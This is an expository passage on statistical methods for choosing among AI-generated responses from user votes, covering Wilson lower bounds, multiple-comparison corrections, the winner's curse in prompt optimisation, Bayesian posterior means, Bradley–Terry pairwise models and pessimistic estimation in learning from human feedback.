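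The simplest such correction uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the chance of any mistaken bound at or below 5%, a developer with N candidates can allow each bound a 5%/N chance of being mistaken. For N = 64 this is 0.078%, which corresponds to a z of 3.16. At that z, the lower bound is 0.37 for six out of six votes and 0.54 for 70 out of 100, so the response with 100 votes ranks first again.

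A z slightly above 2 would have reversed this pair, but at that z seven out of seven would have beaten 70 out of 100. For several values of N, the table shows the z that the union bound gives and the number of votes a perfect record needs to outrank 70 out of 100 at that z. The last column shows the chance that at least one of N responses, each with a true approval of 50%, gets such a record.

| Candidates (N) | z | Perfect record needed | Chance that at least one gets it |
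|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5/5 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 8/8 | 1.9% |
| 16 | 2.73 | 10/10 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.16 | 12/12 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 3.55 | 14/14 | 1.6% |

From 16 candidates on, each fourfold increase in N adds two votes to the required record. The two extra votes make the record four times less likely, which offsets the increase in candidates. Because z grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, the correction remains practical even for long lists.

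Ranking by the lower bound also provides a guarantee. If no bound is above the true approval of its response, the winner's true approval is at least as high as its own bound, which is the highest in the list. A winner with 70 approving votes out of 100, chosen from 64 candidates, would then have a true approval of at least 54%, whichever response it was.

This guarantee, like the bound's confidence level, is only approximate for responses with few votes. A response with a true approval of 37% gets six approvals out of six votes about 0.26% of the time, and its bound of 0.37 is then slightly too high. That chance is more than three times the 0.078% that the correction allows. The Clopper–Pearson bound keeps the guarantee, and at the same confidence level it is 0.30 for six out of six.

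The correction can also change the winner among well-rated responses. In the blue sky example, D ranks above C once z exceeds about 2.6. The union bound gives a z of 2.33 for five candidates, so C would still win, but with 64 candidates z would be high enough for D to rank above C.

### Experiments with rewritten prompts

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a setting similar to voting, with test questions in place of voters. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), identifying what bank customers want (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. Each version's score was the share of n test items that the model answered correctly with it. Under the basic rule, "greedy acceptance", the highest-scoring new version replaced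 the current instruction if it scored higher. To estimate true quality, Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 other items that were not used for selection.

They first checked the formula that predicts how much of a winner's measured lead is real. They chose the best of each set of four rewrites on a small sample of items, then measured its lead over the average rewrite on the remaining items. With samples of 16 items, the lead on the remaining items was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the sample, depending on the model and task. Across sample sizes from 8 to 256, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average, so it works reasonably well in practice.

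The overstatement was much larger over whole runs, which scored up to 80 rewrites on the same items. When Hu and Tang used 16 items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the 600 other items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger test set sometimes led to better instructions too. On TREC, it raised the smaller model's true improvement from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. On GSM8K, it made the scores far more accurate but did not clearly improve the instructions.

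Every rewrite in a round faced the same number of items, so no lower bound could have changed which of the four came first. Caution could only affect whether the winner replaced the current instruction. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for this:

- A McNemar test at the 5% level, which looks only at the items where the old and new instructions differ and asks whether the new one wins more of them than chance would explain. This is close to requiring a lower confidence bound on the improvement to be above zero.
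- Choosing the winner on half of the items and adopting it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule that used a separate pilot experiment to estimate how often rewrites help.

None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the split-half rule ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average and the Bayesian rule 2.1 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The McNemar test did much worse on TREC. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two changes, neither of them harmful, while greedy acceptance made 22, four of them harmful. But the test also missed many real improvements, so the instructions improved by only 6.3 points, compared with 13.7 under greedy acceptance.

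The result partly reflects the first instruction, which was a single sentence such as "Classify the question". On TREC, most first rewrites improved on it. After the first round, between 61% and 96% of rewrites made the instruction worse, depending on the model and task. A strict rule is more useful when most rewrites do harm, but by then it had often rejected the early rewrites that were improvements.

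These test items were scored automatically, not by human voters. Every rewrite was scored on the same items, so all four shared part of the luck, whereas votes on different responses usually come from different people. Each round also built on the winner of the last, which does not happen when a developer chooses once from a fixed list. We can therefore infer little about human votes from the exact number of points. But a small sample can badly overstate how good the winner is with any noisy score, as the proof above shows.

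### Reporting how good the winner is

A developer can estimate the winning response's approval without the winner's curse by collecting new votes on it after the selection. Hu and Tang tested a similar check on instructions, using 64 unused items to score only the first instruction and the one in place near the end of the run. In runs that selected on 16 items, the loop's own scores overstated the improvement by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. Scoring on the 64 new items removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This required 128 extra evaluations on top of about 1,280. Similarly, 64 new human votes on a response with 70% approval would give an estimate with a standard error of 5.7 points.

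If new votes are too expensive, a developer can divide the existing ones, choose the winner with one part and estimate its approval from the other. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version called SIREN for AI systems whose prompts have been tuned on a benchmark. It starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of test questions that the tuning did not use:

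1. Divide the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights. A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

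A statistical resampling method then gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the selection itself. Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the highest score on the same questions used to pick the winner, across 176 combinations of language model, subject, tuning method and budget. On average, the highest score was between 1.0 and 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. They also used both methods to judge whether the tuned system was better than the untuned one. The highest score led to the wrong conclusion in 67 cases and SIREN in 9.

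These comparisons make SIREN look better than it would to someone picking a single winner. The experiments used τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal when scores lie between 0 and 1. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The reference value uses the same weighting, so it is close to the average quality of the shortlist, and even a winner that really is better than average appears overstated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include such differences between reporting rules. A developer who will show users only the top response needs an estimate for that response, and collecting new votes is a more direct way to get it.

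Lucky selection can also help prevent a developer from accepting a false improvement. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) studied what happens when a developer picks the best of several models on a set of test items, trains it further and then has to decide whether the new version is better. The chosen model's old score is too high, by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average in their experiments, so the usual advice is to test both versions on new items. However, the new version usually shares only part of the old one's luck, so reusing the old items tends to understate any improvement. Chen and Li proved that, with a suitable exact test, reuse keeps the chance of accepting a version that is no better at or below 5%, provided the developer fixes the plan for further training before seeing the test scores.

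Reuse also saves money because the old model's answers are already available, so 256 new answers allow 256 comparisons instead of 128. In two planned experiments, however, reuse led to about the same final accuracy as testing on new items: 0.2 points higher in one and 0.2 points lower in the other.

The same reasoning suggests that a stored response that won partly by luck will be harder to replace by mistake, but also harder to replace when a new response is better. The protection against mistaken replacement depends on testing only one new response. If a developer generates 50 and compares only the highest-scoring one with the stored response, that new response's score also benefits from selection.

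Chen and Li's choice of an exact test matters most when there is little evidence. If the old and new versions differ on only three items, a test based on the normal approximation accepts the new version whenever it wins all three. When the two versions are equally good, this happens 12.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The exact test never accepts a new version when only three items differ.

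## When another score chooses better than the lower bound

The lower bound gives low scores to all responses with few votes, including good ones. A developer who has to choose using only the existing votes could instead rank by the raw proportion, an upper confidence bound, or the posterior mean. The posterior mean is a response's expected approval given its votes and a prior belief about how good responses usually are. If the prior is accurate and the aim is the highest expected approval, the posterior mean is the best of the four scores. The lower bound is more useful when the prior is unknown or the main aim is to avoid a bad response.

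### Ranking by the posterior mean

The usual prior for a share of positive votes is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that responses differ less in quality. After X thumbs-up from n votes, the posterior mean is

(X + a) / (n + a + b)

The prior therefore works like giving every response *a* imaginary thumbs-up and *b* imaginary thumbs-down before anyone votes. *Bayesian ranking for rated items* (2017) calls these imaginary votes "ghost ratings" and extends the method to star ratings, with a separate number of them for each number of stars.

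When the prior is accurate, choosing by this score gives average approval at least as high as any other rule that uses only the votes, including the lower bound at any z. Once the votes are in, each response i has a posterior mean m(i). If a rule picks response i, the expected approval of its pick is m(i), which can't be higher than the highest posterior mean in the list. This is true for every possible set of votes, so it is also true on average.

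The posterior mean also removes the winner's curse, and Smith and Winkler proposed it for that purpose in 2006. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their advice to combine the estimates with a prior and then "rank and choose among alternatives based on the posterior means". Their reason is that the raw proportion is unbiased only for a given true approval, but a developer knows only the votes. The posterior mean is right on average given the observed votes, and because those votes determine the winner, picking the winner doesn't bias it.

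The previous section's example had ten responses with 25 votes each. A Beta(14, 6) prior matches its assumed mean of 70% and standard deviation of 10 points, and is equivalent to adding 20 imaginary votes, 14 of them thumbs-up. A winner with 23 thumbs-up out of 25 has 92% approval, but its posterior mean is 37/45, or 82%, which is close to the 81% calculated for the typical winner in that example.

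When responses have equal vote counts and a shared prior, the lower bound, posterior mean and upper bound all rank them in the same order as the raw proportion.

### How the prior changes the order

The table scores three records under two priors and with the Wilson bounds at z = 1.96.

| Thumbs-up / votes | Raw proportion | Posterior mean, Beta(1, 1) | Posterior mean, Beta(10, 10) | Wilson lower bound | Wilson upper bound |
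|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.565 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.567 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 70/100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Beta(1, 1) treats every approval rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. It adds only two imaginary votes, so 3/3 stays first, followed by 70/100 and 7/10. Under Beta(10, 10), about two-thirds of responses have an approval rate between 39% and 61%. Responses that nearly everyone likes are then so rare that three unanimous votes are probably luck, and 3/3 drops to last, just behind 7/10. The Wilson lower bound ranks 70/100 first, 3/3 second and 7/10 third.

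Both priors pull 7/10 and 70/100 down towards 50%, and 7/10 moves further because it has fewer votes. If responses usually score above 70%, a prior that reflects this pulls both scores up, and 7/10 overtakes 70/100. Under a Beta(8, 2) prior, for example, their posterior means are 0.75 and 0.71. The lower bound always ranks 70/100 higher, because at any fixed proportion above zero it rises with the number of votes.

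The scores still often agree on the winner. Beta(14, 6) ranks the five responses about the blue sky C, D, B, A, E, the same order as the Wilson bound at z = 1.96.

### When the lower bound picks the worse response

Suppose that the approval rates of responses follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with a mean of 70%. One response has 60 thumbs-up from 100 votes and another has two from two. The Wilson lower bound is 0.50 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. The posterior means are 0.61 and 0.75, so ranking by posterior mean chooses the second, which has about an 86% probability of being the better response.

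The 100 votes are good evidence that the first response is worse than average. Even a response whose only vote is a thumbs-down has a posterior mean of 7/11, or 0.64, and would be a better choice.

The next table compares the scores over many such choices, each between a response with two votes and one with 100. Each entry is the average true approval of the chosen response. True approval follows Beta(7, 3) in one column and Beta(3, 7) in the other.

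| Rule | Average response liked by 70% | Average response liked by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Wilson lower bound | 70.9% | 32.8% |
| Wilson upper bound | 72.8% | 30.9% |
| Raw proportion | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Posterior mean, Beta(1, 1) | 74.9% | 34.9% |
| Posterior mean, correct prior | 75.8% | 35.8% |
| Perfect knowledge | 77.8% | 37.8% |

When most responses are good, choosing by the lower bound is barely better than choosing at random. A response with two votes can never have a bound above 0.34, so the rule picks the response with 100 votes about 98% of the time, whether or not people liked it.

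The raw proportion does well here because only one response has few enough votes to win by luck. In the previous section's example with 20 weaker responses, it chose a weaker one 99% of the time. A posterior mean with a poor prior does little better. Under Beta(1, 1), a weaker response with three thumbs-up scores 0.80, while the better response typically scores 0.74, and a weaker one wins about 85% of the time. Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 60% and counts as 20 votes, reduces this to about 9%. The Wilson bound almost never chose a weaker response, and it needed no prior.

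Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, criticise the lower bound with a different goal in mind. They want to choose an option whose regret stays below the lowest possible limit with, say, 90% probability, given the data and a prior. Their counterexample has one option of known value and several uncertain options that are probably better. In terms of votes, suppose exactly 60% of readers like one response, and nine others each have a posterior mean of 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. At any z above 2, the known response has the highest lower bound, even though each of the others has about a 98% probability of being better.

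In simulations on artificial data, Petrik and colleagues found that choosing the highest posterior mean had lower regret than a published lower-bound method. That method subtracts a very large allowance, 7.6 standard deviations in the smallest simulation, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence about a z of 1.96. But they also tried other allowances and found none that beat the posterior mean. Their own method, which picks at random among several options with probabilities calculated to hedge against a large regret, did better still.

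### What theory says without a prior

Without a prior, one can only ask how a rule does for each possible set of true approval rates. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study this question for a one-off choice among N options with a fixed set of observations. They compare all scores of the form

p̂ + α/√n

A negative α gives a lower bound, zero gives the raw proportion and a positive α gives an upper bound. The largest adjustment considered is β = √(2 log(N/δ)), which makes all N confidence intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The Wilson bound penalises small samples in much the same way, although it does not have exactly this form because its allowance also depends on p̂.

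#### The worst case

Their first result is that caution makes almost no difference in the worst case. For every α between −β and β, the expected regret is at most

12 × √(log(N/δ)/n_min)

where n_min is the smallest number of observations that any option has, and δ is set to √(32 log(N/δ)/n_min). They also prove that no rule can have a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min. The pessimistic, neutral and optimistic scores are therefore all within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

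The worst case depends on the response with the fewest votes. A response with three votes could be the best or the worst in the list, and no rule can reliably identify which. Ranking by the lower bound will miss it if it is good, but switching to the upper bound means picking it even if it is bad.

This guarantee is of little use for realistic numbers of votes. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, and with five candidates, its limit on regret only falls below 1 once every response has about 340 votes.

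#### A limit on the lower bound's regret

A much simpler argument separates the scores. Let B be the best response and W the one with the highest lower bound. L and U are the lower and upper ends of each response's interval. If the intervals contain the true approval rates, then

p(B) − p(W) ≤ p(B) − L(W) ≤ p(B) − L(B) ≤ U(B) − L(B)

1. The first step holds because W's true approval is at least its lower bound.
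2. The second holds because W has the highest lower bound, so L(W) is at least L(B).
3. The third holds because B's true approval is at most its upper bound.

If the interval extends a distance b on either side of the estimate, the regret is at most 2b(B), twice the uncertainty of the best option, B. Xiao and colleagues call the inequality folklore and cite a version in a 2020 paper by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare.

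The same reasoning gives a limit of b(B) + b(W) for the raw proportion and 2b(W) for the upper bound, where W is now the winner under that score. Both limits depend on how uncertain the winner is, whereas the lower bound's limit depends only on the best response. The upper bound also tends to pick uncertain winners.

In the blue sky example, C's Wilson interval runs from 0.80 to 0.93. If C is the best response, the one chosen by the lower bound is at most 13 points worse than C. A has only three votes and an interval from 0.44 to 1.00, so if A is the best, the chosen response could be up to 56 points worse than A. The argument also works for any other response in place of B, so the regret stays small if at least one response has many votes and is nearly as good as the best.

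#### Simulations with 100 options

Xiao and colleagues tested the scores on 100 options whose true values were spaced evenly, 0.01 apart. Each observation had a standard deviation of 1, which is at least twice that of a single vote. They ran every rule 500 times on each of four kinds of data set:

- The best option received 30% of all observations, and the other 99 shared the rest equally.
- The tenth-best option received 30%, and the others shared the rest equally.
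- The best option received only 0.01%.
- The ten best options all received very few.

The lower bound had the lowest regret in the first two cases, and the upper bound had the lowest in the last two. So the lower bound works better when at least one good option has plenty of data, but worse when the good options are the ones with little data.

If the number of observations is unrelated to quality, the lower bound has the advantage once there are more than a few options. It works well if at least one good option is well sampled, while the other two scores require good data on all the worse options. If two out of five options, picked at random, get nearly all the data, Xiao and colleagues' regret limit is lowest for the lower bound with a probability of at least 90%. In further simulations, the lower and upper bounds each did better half the time with two options, and the lower bound did better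 in nearly all cases as the number of options grew.

On a real site, vote counts are usually not random. The data resemble the first two simulations if editors or an earlier ranking have given good responses more exposure, and the last two if newer models write better responses that few people have seen.

#### No rule is best everywhere

Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule does nearly as well as possible in every situation. With two options, a rule can give the first a small head start and still be near-optimal in the worst case. If the first option really is better, this rule makes far fewer mistakes than a neutral one. A rule with the opposite head start has the same advantage when the second is better. No single rule can match both, and the ratio between its regret and that of the rule that favours the better option grows without limit as data accumulate. The practical difference can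 still be small, because the regrets in the proof shrink towards zero, so a rule can have a thousand times the regret of another and almost never make a mistake.

To separate the scores, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when we already know which option is best. This difficulty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of the best option. By that standard, the lower bound is nearly optimal, while the raw proportion and the upper bound can be arbitrarily bad. In their example, the best option has more and more data, and a rival that is 0.1 worse has a single noisy observation. The rival is chosen at least half the time under the upper bound and about 46% of the time under the raw proportion, however much data the best option has.

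This standard barely penalises a rule for missing a good option that has few observations, which is the lower bound's typical mistake. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, the standard describes what pessimism is good at, but it doesn't show that a developer should want that.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) argue in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that the lower bound's choice is nearly as good as that of any policy the data cover well, including the policy that produced the data. A site that already shows mostly good responses therefore risks little by switching to the lower bound. An upper bound can do much worse in a single choice, because if every option but one has plenty of data, it picks the remaining option even when several of the others are good. Choosing by the upper bound helps when the choice is one of many and each brings new data.

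### The dispute over the Wilson ranking

*How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a LessWrong post, argues that sites should replace the Wilson bound with the posterior mean. It calls the bound complicated, poorly motivated and "insufficiently parameterized", meaning the formula is the same for every site, however good its content usually is. The post recommends fitting a and b to all the votes on a site.

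Its main example compares a record of 5 thumbs-up out of 5 with one of 40 out of 50. The Wilson bound ranks 40 out of 50 higher whatever the prior, by 0.67 to 0.57 at z = 1.96. With a Beta(5, 5) prior, the posterior mean also ranks it higher, by 0.75 to 0.67. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior has the same average of 50%, but it assumes that nearly all readers like a given response or nearly all dislike it. A response with 5 out of 5 is then probably one of the popular ones, and its posterior mean is higher, by 0.92 to 0.79.

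Several commenters defended the bound. One had ranked vendors by customer feedback with both the Wilson and the Jeffreys intervals, and remembered differences of no more than about 10%. But both scores are lower bounds, so their similarity doesn't help in choosing between a bound and a mean. Another commenter made the better objection that badly chosen values of a and b could make the Bayesian score much worse, and suggested comparing the methods on test data first. Nobody in the discussion reported such a comparison, so the post's claim of greater accuracy is supported only by the theory, which assumes a good prior.

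The programmer Evan Miller, who popularised the Wilson ranking, later called it a "hack" in *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012). He says it works because it roughly matches what people want at the top of a list, which is items that are unlikely to be bad. He proposes a replacement that starts from a beta prior, usually Beta(1, 1), and adds a "loss multiple", which is how many times worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. For a loss multiple of k, an item's score is the value that its true approval has a 1/(1 + k) chance of falling below.

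Miller suggests a loss multiple of 5, which gives scores of 0.65 for 70/100, 0.64 for 3/3 and 0.54 for 7/10. 3/3 would come first with a multiple of 4. Only the loss multiple makes the ranking cautious, so a developer can express a dislike of risk without assuming that new items are bad.

The loss multiple also shows how cautious the usual settings are. A lower bound with a 2.5% chance of being too high corresponds to a multiple of 39, so ranking at z = 1.96 roughly amounts to treating a response ranked too high as 39 times worse than one ranked too low. Reddit's later z of 1.28 corresponds to a multiple of 9, and the earlier value of 1.0 to a little over 5.

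Miller's loss function measures errors in an item's place on a long list, so it fits less well when a developer picks a single response. In that case, ranking a worse response too high is the same mistake as ranking the better one too low, and the size of the mistake is the difference in approval between them. If mistakes matter in proportion to their size, the loss multiple no longer applies and the posterior mean is again the best score.

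Miller (2014) returns to a lower bound in a later essay, *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, this time using a Bayesian interval. The formula adds one imaginary vote for each number of stars and subtracts 1.65 standard deviations from the resulting mean. Miller says minimising a loss function would be more rigorous, but the bound is much easier to calculate and has worked well for thumbs votes.

### When a cautious score is justified

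The most common argument for caution is that bad responses hurt more than good ones help. *Bayesian ranking for rated items* accounts for this by giving each rating a value and ranking items by their expected value. For a taxi service where five stars is normal, it suggests values of 1 for five stars, −2 for four and −10 for the lowest rating.

With thumbs votes, however, such values don't change the order. Suppose each reader who likes a response brings a gain of g and each reader who dislikes it a cost of c. A response with posterior mean m has an expected value of

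m × g − (1 − m) × c = m × (g + c) − c

The expected value of showing a response rises with its posterior mean, however much harm a dislike does, so the response with the highest posterior mean is still the best choice. Greater harm from a dislike only affects whether to show any response at all. If a dislike does nine times as much harm as a like does good, the best response is worth showing only if its posterior mean is above 90%.

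Caution changes the choice when the harm depends on the response's overall approval in some other way. A company might care little whether 65% or 75% of readers like a response, but care a lot if most dislike it. With the Beta(7, 3) prior, the chance that most readers dislike a response is 3.3% for the one with two thumbs-up from two votes and 1.1% for the one with 60 from 100. A company that only wants to avoid this outcome should pick the second response, which also has the higher lower bound. Petrik and colleagues also accept that a lower bound is the right score when the goal is a choice that will reach a high value with a given confidence.

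Not knowing the prior is the other good reason for caution. In the earlier table, a developer who assumed Beta(7, 3) when Beta(3, 7) was correct would get an average approval of 30.9%, compared with 32.8% for the lower bound. A developer who made the opposite mistake, wrongly assuming that most responses were bad, would get 70.9%, the same as the lower bound.

A developer with votes on many earlier responses can estimate the prior instead of guessing. If m is the average true approval and s its standard deviation across responses, then

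a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

and a is m times this total. The raw proportions vary more than the true approval rates, so s² is their variance minus the average squared standard error. *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both use hierarchical models, which estimate the prior and the individual values together.

The LessWrong post estimates the average from all votes on the site, which gives the most weight to the responses with the most votes. If those are better than usual, the prior will be too favourable to new responses. Using one prior for all responses may also be wrong. If editors promote responses they consider good, a high vote count is itself a sign of quality, and responses with few votes need a lower prior.

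Some evidence suggests that an imperfect prior can still help. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and on real data at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But those results concern how accurately the method estimates a winner's value, and a more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better choice.

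## What changes when the votes are pairwise

When people choose between two responses instead of rating each one separately, a developer can still calculate each response's win rate and apply the Wilson formula to it. The resulting lower bound accounts for the number of votes but not the strength of the opponents, so it can rank responses in the wrong order. A Bradley–Terry model corrects for opponent strength, and its estimated scores also have lower confidence bounds.

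### Why a win rate can mislead

Suppose response F wins four of its five comparisons with weak responses, and response G wins six of its ten with strong ones. At z = 1.96, the Wilson lower bound is 0.38 for F and 0.31 for G, so F ranks first even though G faced harder comparisons. More votes at the same win rates would not change this order. With 400 wins out of 500 for F and 600 out of 1,000 for G, the bounds would be 0.76 and 0.57.

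A win rate also needs a rule for ties. For a response with six wins, two ties and two losses, the Wilson lower bound is 0.41 if the developer drops the ties, 0.40 if each tie counts as half a win, and 0.31 if each tie counts as a loss. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025), Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and any other vote as two wins or two losses. This doubles the apparent number of votes, so the usual standard error formula gives a result too small by a factor of 1.4 unless the analyst corrects for it.

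A vote for one response is a vote against another, so the win rates of two responses compared with each other are not independent. If G wins six of ten votes against H, H wins the other four, so the standard error of the gap between these win rates is twice that of either rate. Treating the rates as independent would give a standard error only 1.4 times that of either rate, which would overstate the evidence for G.

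### A lower bound on strength

For a fixed set of responses, write θ_i for the strength of response i. The Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j is then

P_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, the log-likelihood of the votes is

ℓ(θ) = Σ over pairs of [w_ij log P_ij + w_ji log P_ji]

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that maximise this sum. At the maximum, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Because only the gaps between strengths matter, the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average strength.

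The standard errors come from the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the strengths move away from their best values. If voters compared i and j n_ij times, the matrix has these entries:

- On the diagonal, the sum of n_ij P_ij(1 − P_ij) over all of i's opponents.
- Off the diagonal, −n_ij P_ij(1 − P_ij).

A comparison is most informative when the responses are evenly matched, since P(1 − P) is then 0.25. It is only 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time. After fixing the zero point, one inverts the matrix, and the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, prove that for many items with enough randomly chosen opponents, a simpler formula is accurate:

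SE(θ_i) ≈ 1 / √(Σ_j n_ij P_ij(1 − P_ij))

The lower bound is then L_i = θ_i − z × SE(θ_i), with the estimated strengths in place of the true ones.

To apply this to F and G, suppose many earlier votes put the weak opponents' strength at −1 and the strong opponents' at +1, on a scale where an average response is 0.

| Response | Wins | Opponents' strength | Estimated strength | Standard error | Lower bound |
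|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4/5 | −1 | 0.39 | 1.12 | −1.81 |
| G | 6/10 | +1 | 1.41 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

G now ranks first by both the estimate and the lower bound. The estimates imply that G would beat an average response 80% of the time, and that F would do so 60% of the time. At the lower bounds, the figures are 54% for G and 14% for F.

The choice of zero point can change the order of the lower bounds, though not the order of the estimates. Suppose J is estimated to be 0.5 stronger than K, with a standard error of 0.4. If K is the zero point, its strength is 0 by definition, so its lower bound is also 0. J's lower bound is −0.28, so K ranks first. If J is the zero point, J ranks first. Centring the strengths on their average treats the two responses equally and puts J first. Calculating a lower bound on the difference between two responses also avoids the problem.

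The precision of a difference depends on all the votes that connect the two responses, including indirect ones. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove an error limit based partly on "effective resistance", which treats each compared pair as a wire that conducts better when it has more votes. If J and K are evenly matched, 40 direct votes give a standard error of 0.32 for their difference. If voters instead compared each of them 40 times with an equally strong third response, the standard error is 0.45. With both sets of votes, it is 0.26.

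### Undefeated responses and separate groups

Suppose a response wins all five of its comparisons with average responses. The likelihood of this record is 97% at a strength of 5 and 99.98% at a strength of 10, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the strength increases. The estimated strength is therefore infinite. The standard error is also infinite, because P(1 − P) shrinks towards zero.

Software may still print a number, but the number depends on where it stops searching. If it stops at 5, the lower bound at z = 1.96 is −5.7, and if it stops at 10, the bound is −120. The undefeated response then ranks last for no good reason. The same problem occurs whenever the responses can be split into two groups where no member of one has beaten any member of the other.

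A prior solves this. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, five wins out of five give an estimate of about 1.18 and a lower bound of −0.24. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) describes a Bayesian version of the model that draws many plausible sets of strengths and ranks items by their average strength. A developer could use a low percentile of the same draws as a lower bound. If all the opponents are equally strong, the Wilson bound on the win rate also works. For five wins out of five it is 0.57, which corresponds to a strength of 0.26 against average opponents.

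*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proposes adding a small number of imaginary wins in both directions to every pair that has been compared. This makes all the estimates finite as long as a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other.

If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, the votes don't determine how the groups rank against each other. Suppose voters compare three older responses among themselves and two newer ones with each other, but never an old one with a new one. Adding 10 to both new responses' strengths would leave the likelihood of the votes unchanged. A prior would still produce a complete ranking, but the order between the groups would reflect the assumption that both have similar average strengths.

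A few votes between the old and new responses are not enough to fix this. With two such votes, one favouring each group, the standard error of the difference between an old and a new response is at least 1.4, however many votes there are within the groups. A developer who adds new responses should therefore collect enough votes comparing them with the old ones.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

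In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend the lower bound to responses that share features. Each response has a list of d known features, φ, and its true reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. Votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards as strengths. For a single prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Find the weights θ̂ that make the T recorded votes most likely.
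2. Calculate the matrix S, the average of xxᵀ over all votes, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. S is large in directions that voters have often compared and small in directions they have rarely compared.
3. Form a confidence set of all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f.
4. Score each response by the lowest reward that any weights in the set give it, and choose the response with the highest score.

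The score has the familiar form of an estimate minus an allowance:

θ̂·(φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

Here λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and v is a reference list of features that serves as the zero point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data. The size of the set is

f = C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²T) + λB²)

where C is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, and γ gets smaller as the possible range of rewards grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights. The chosen response is then worse than the best one by at most twice the best response's allowance, by the same argument as for the lower bound on thumbs votes.

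This limit is useful only if the votes cover the best response well, meaning that we can use them to estimate the difference between it and the reference accurately enough. We don't need much information about bad responses. As with thumbs votes, if the data cover the best response poorly, the chosen response will still be nearly as good as the best well-covered one.

#### Where the plain estimate fails

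Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses to prove that caution is valuable. To apply this to the blue sky prompt, suppose a made-up fact lowers the true reward by 1 and a helpful example raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Made-up fact | Helpful example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the voters compare responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the helpful example. The last voter compares 2 with 3, which differ only in the made-up fact. Although 3 is better, the Bradley–Terry model gives this voter a 27% chance of choosing 2. If that happens, the plain estimate gives made-up facts a positive weight, and the highest-scoring response is 1 or 2, both of which are at least 1 point worse than response 4. Adding more comparisons of 1 with 2 does not correct this.

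The pessimistic method scores response 3, the reference, at exactly 0. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, responses 1 and 2 can't score above their true rewards, which are negative, so the method never picks them. With 100 votes, their allowances are about ten times as large as response 4's. As votes accumulate, response 4's allowance shrinks towards zero and the method eventually chooses it, even though nobody compared it with another response.

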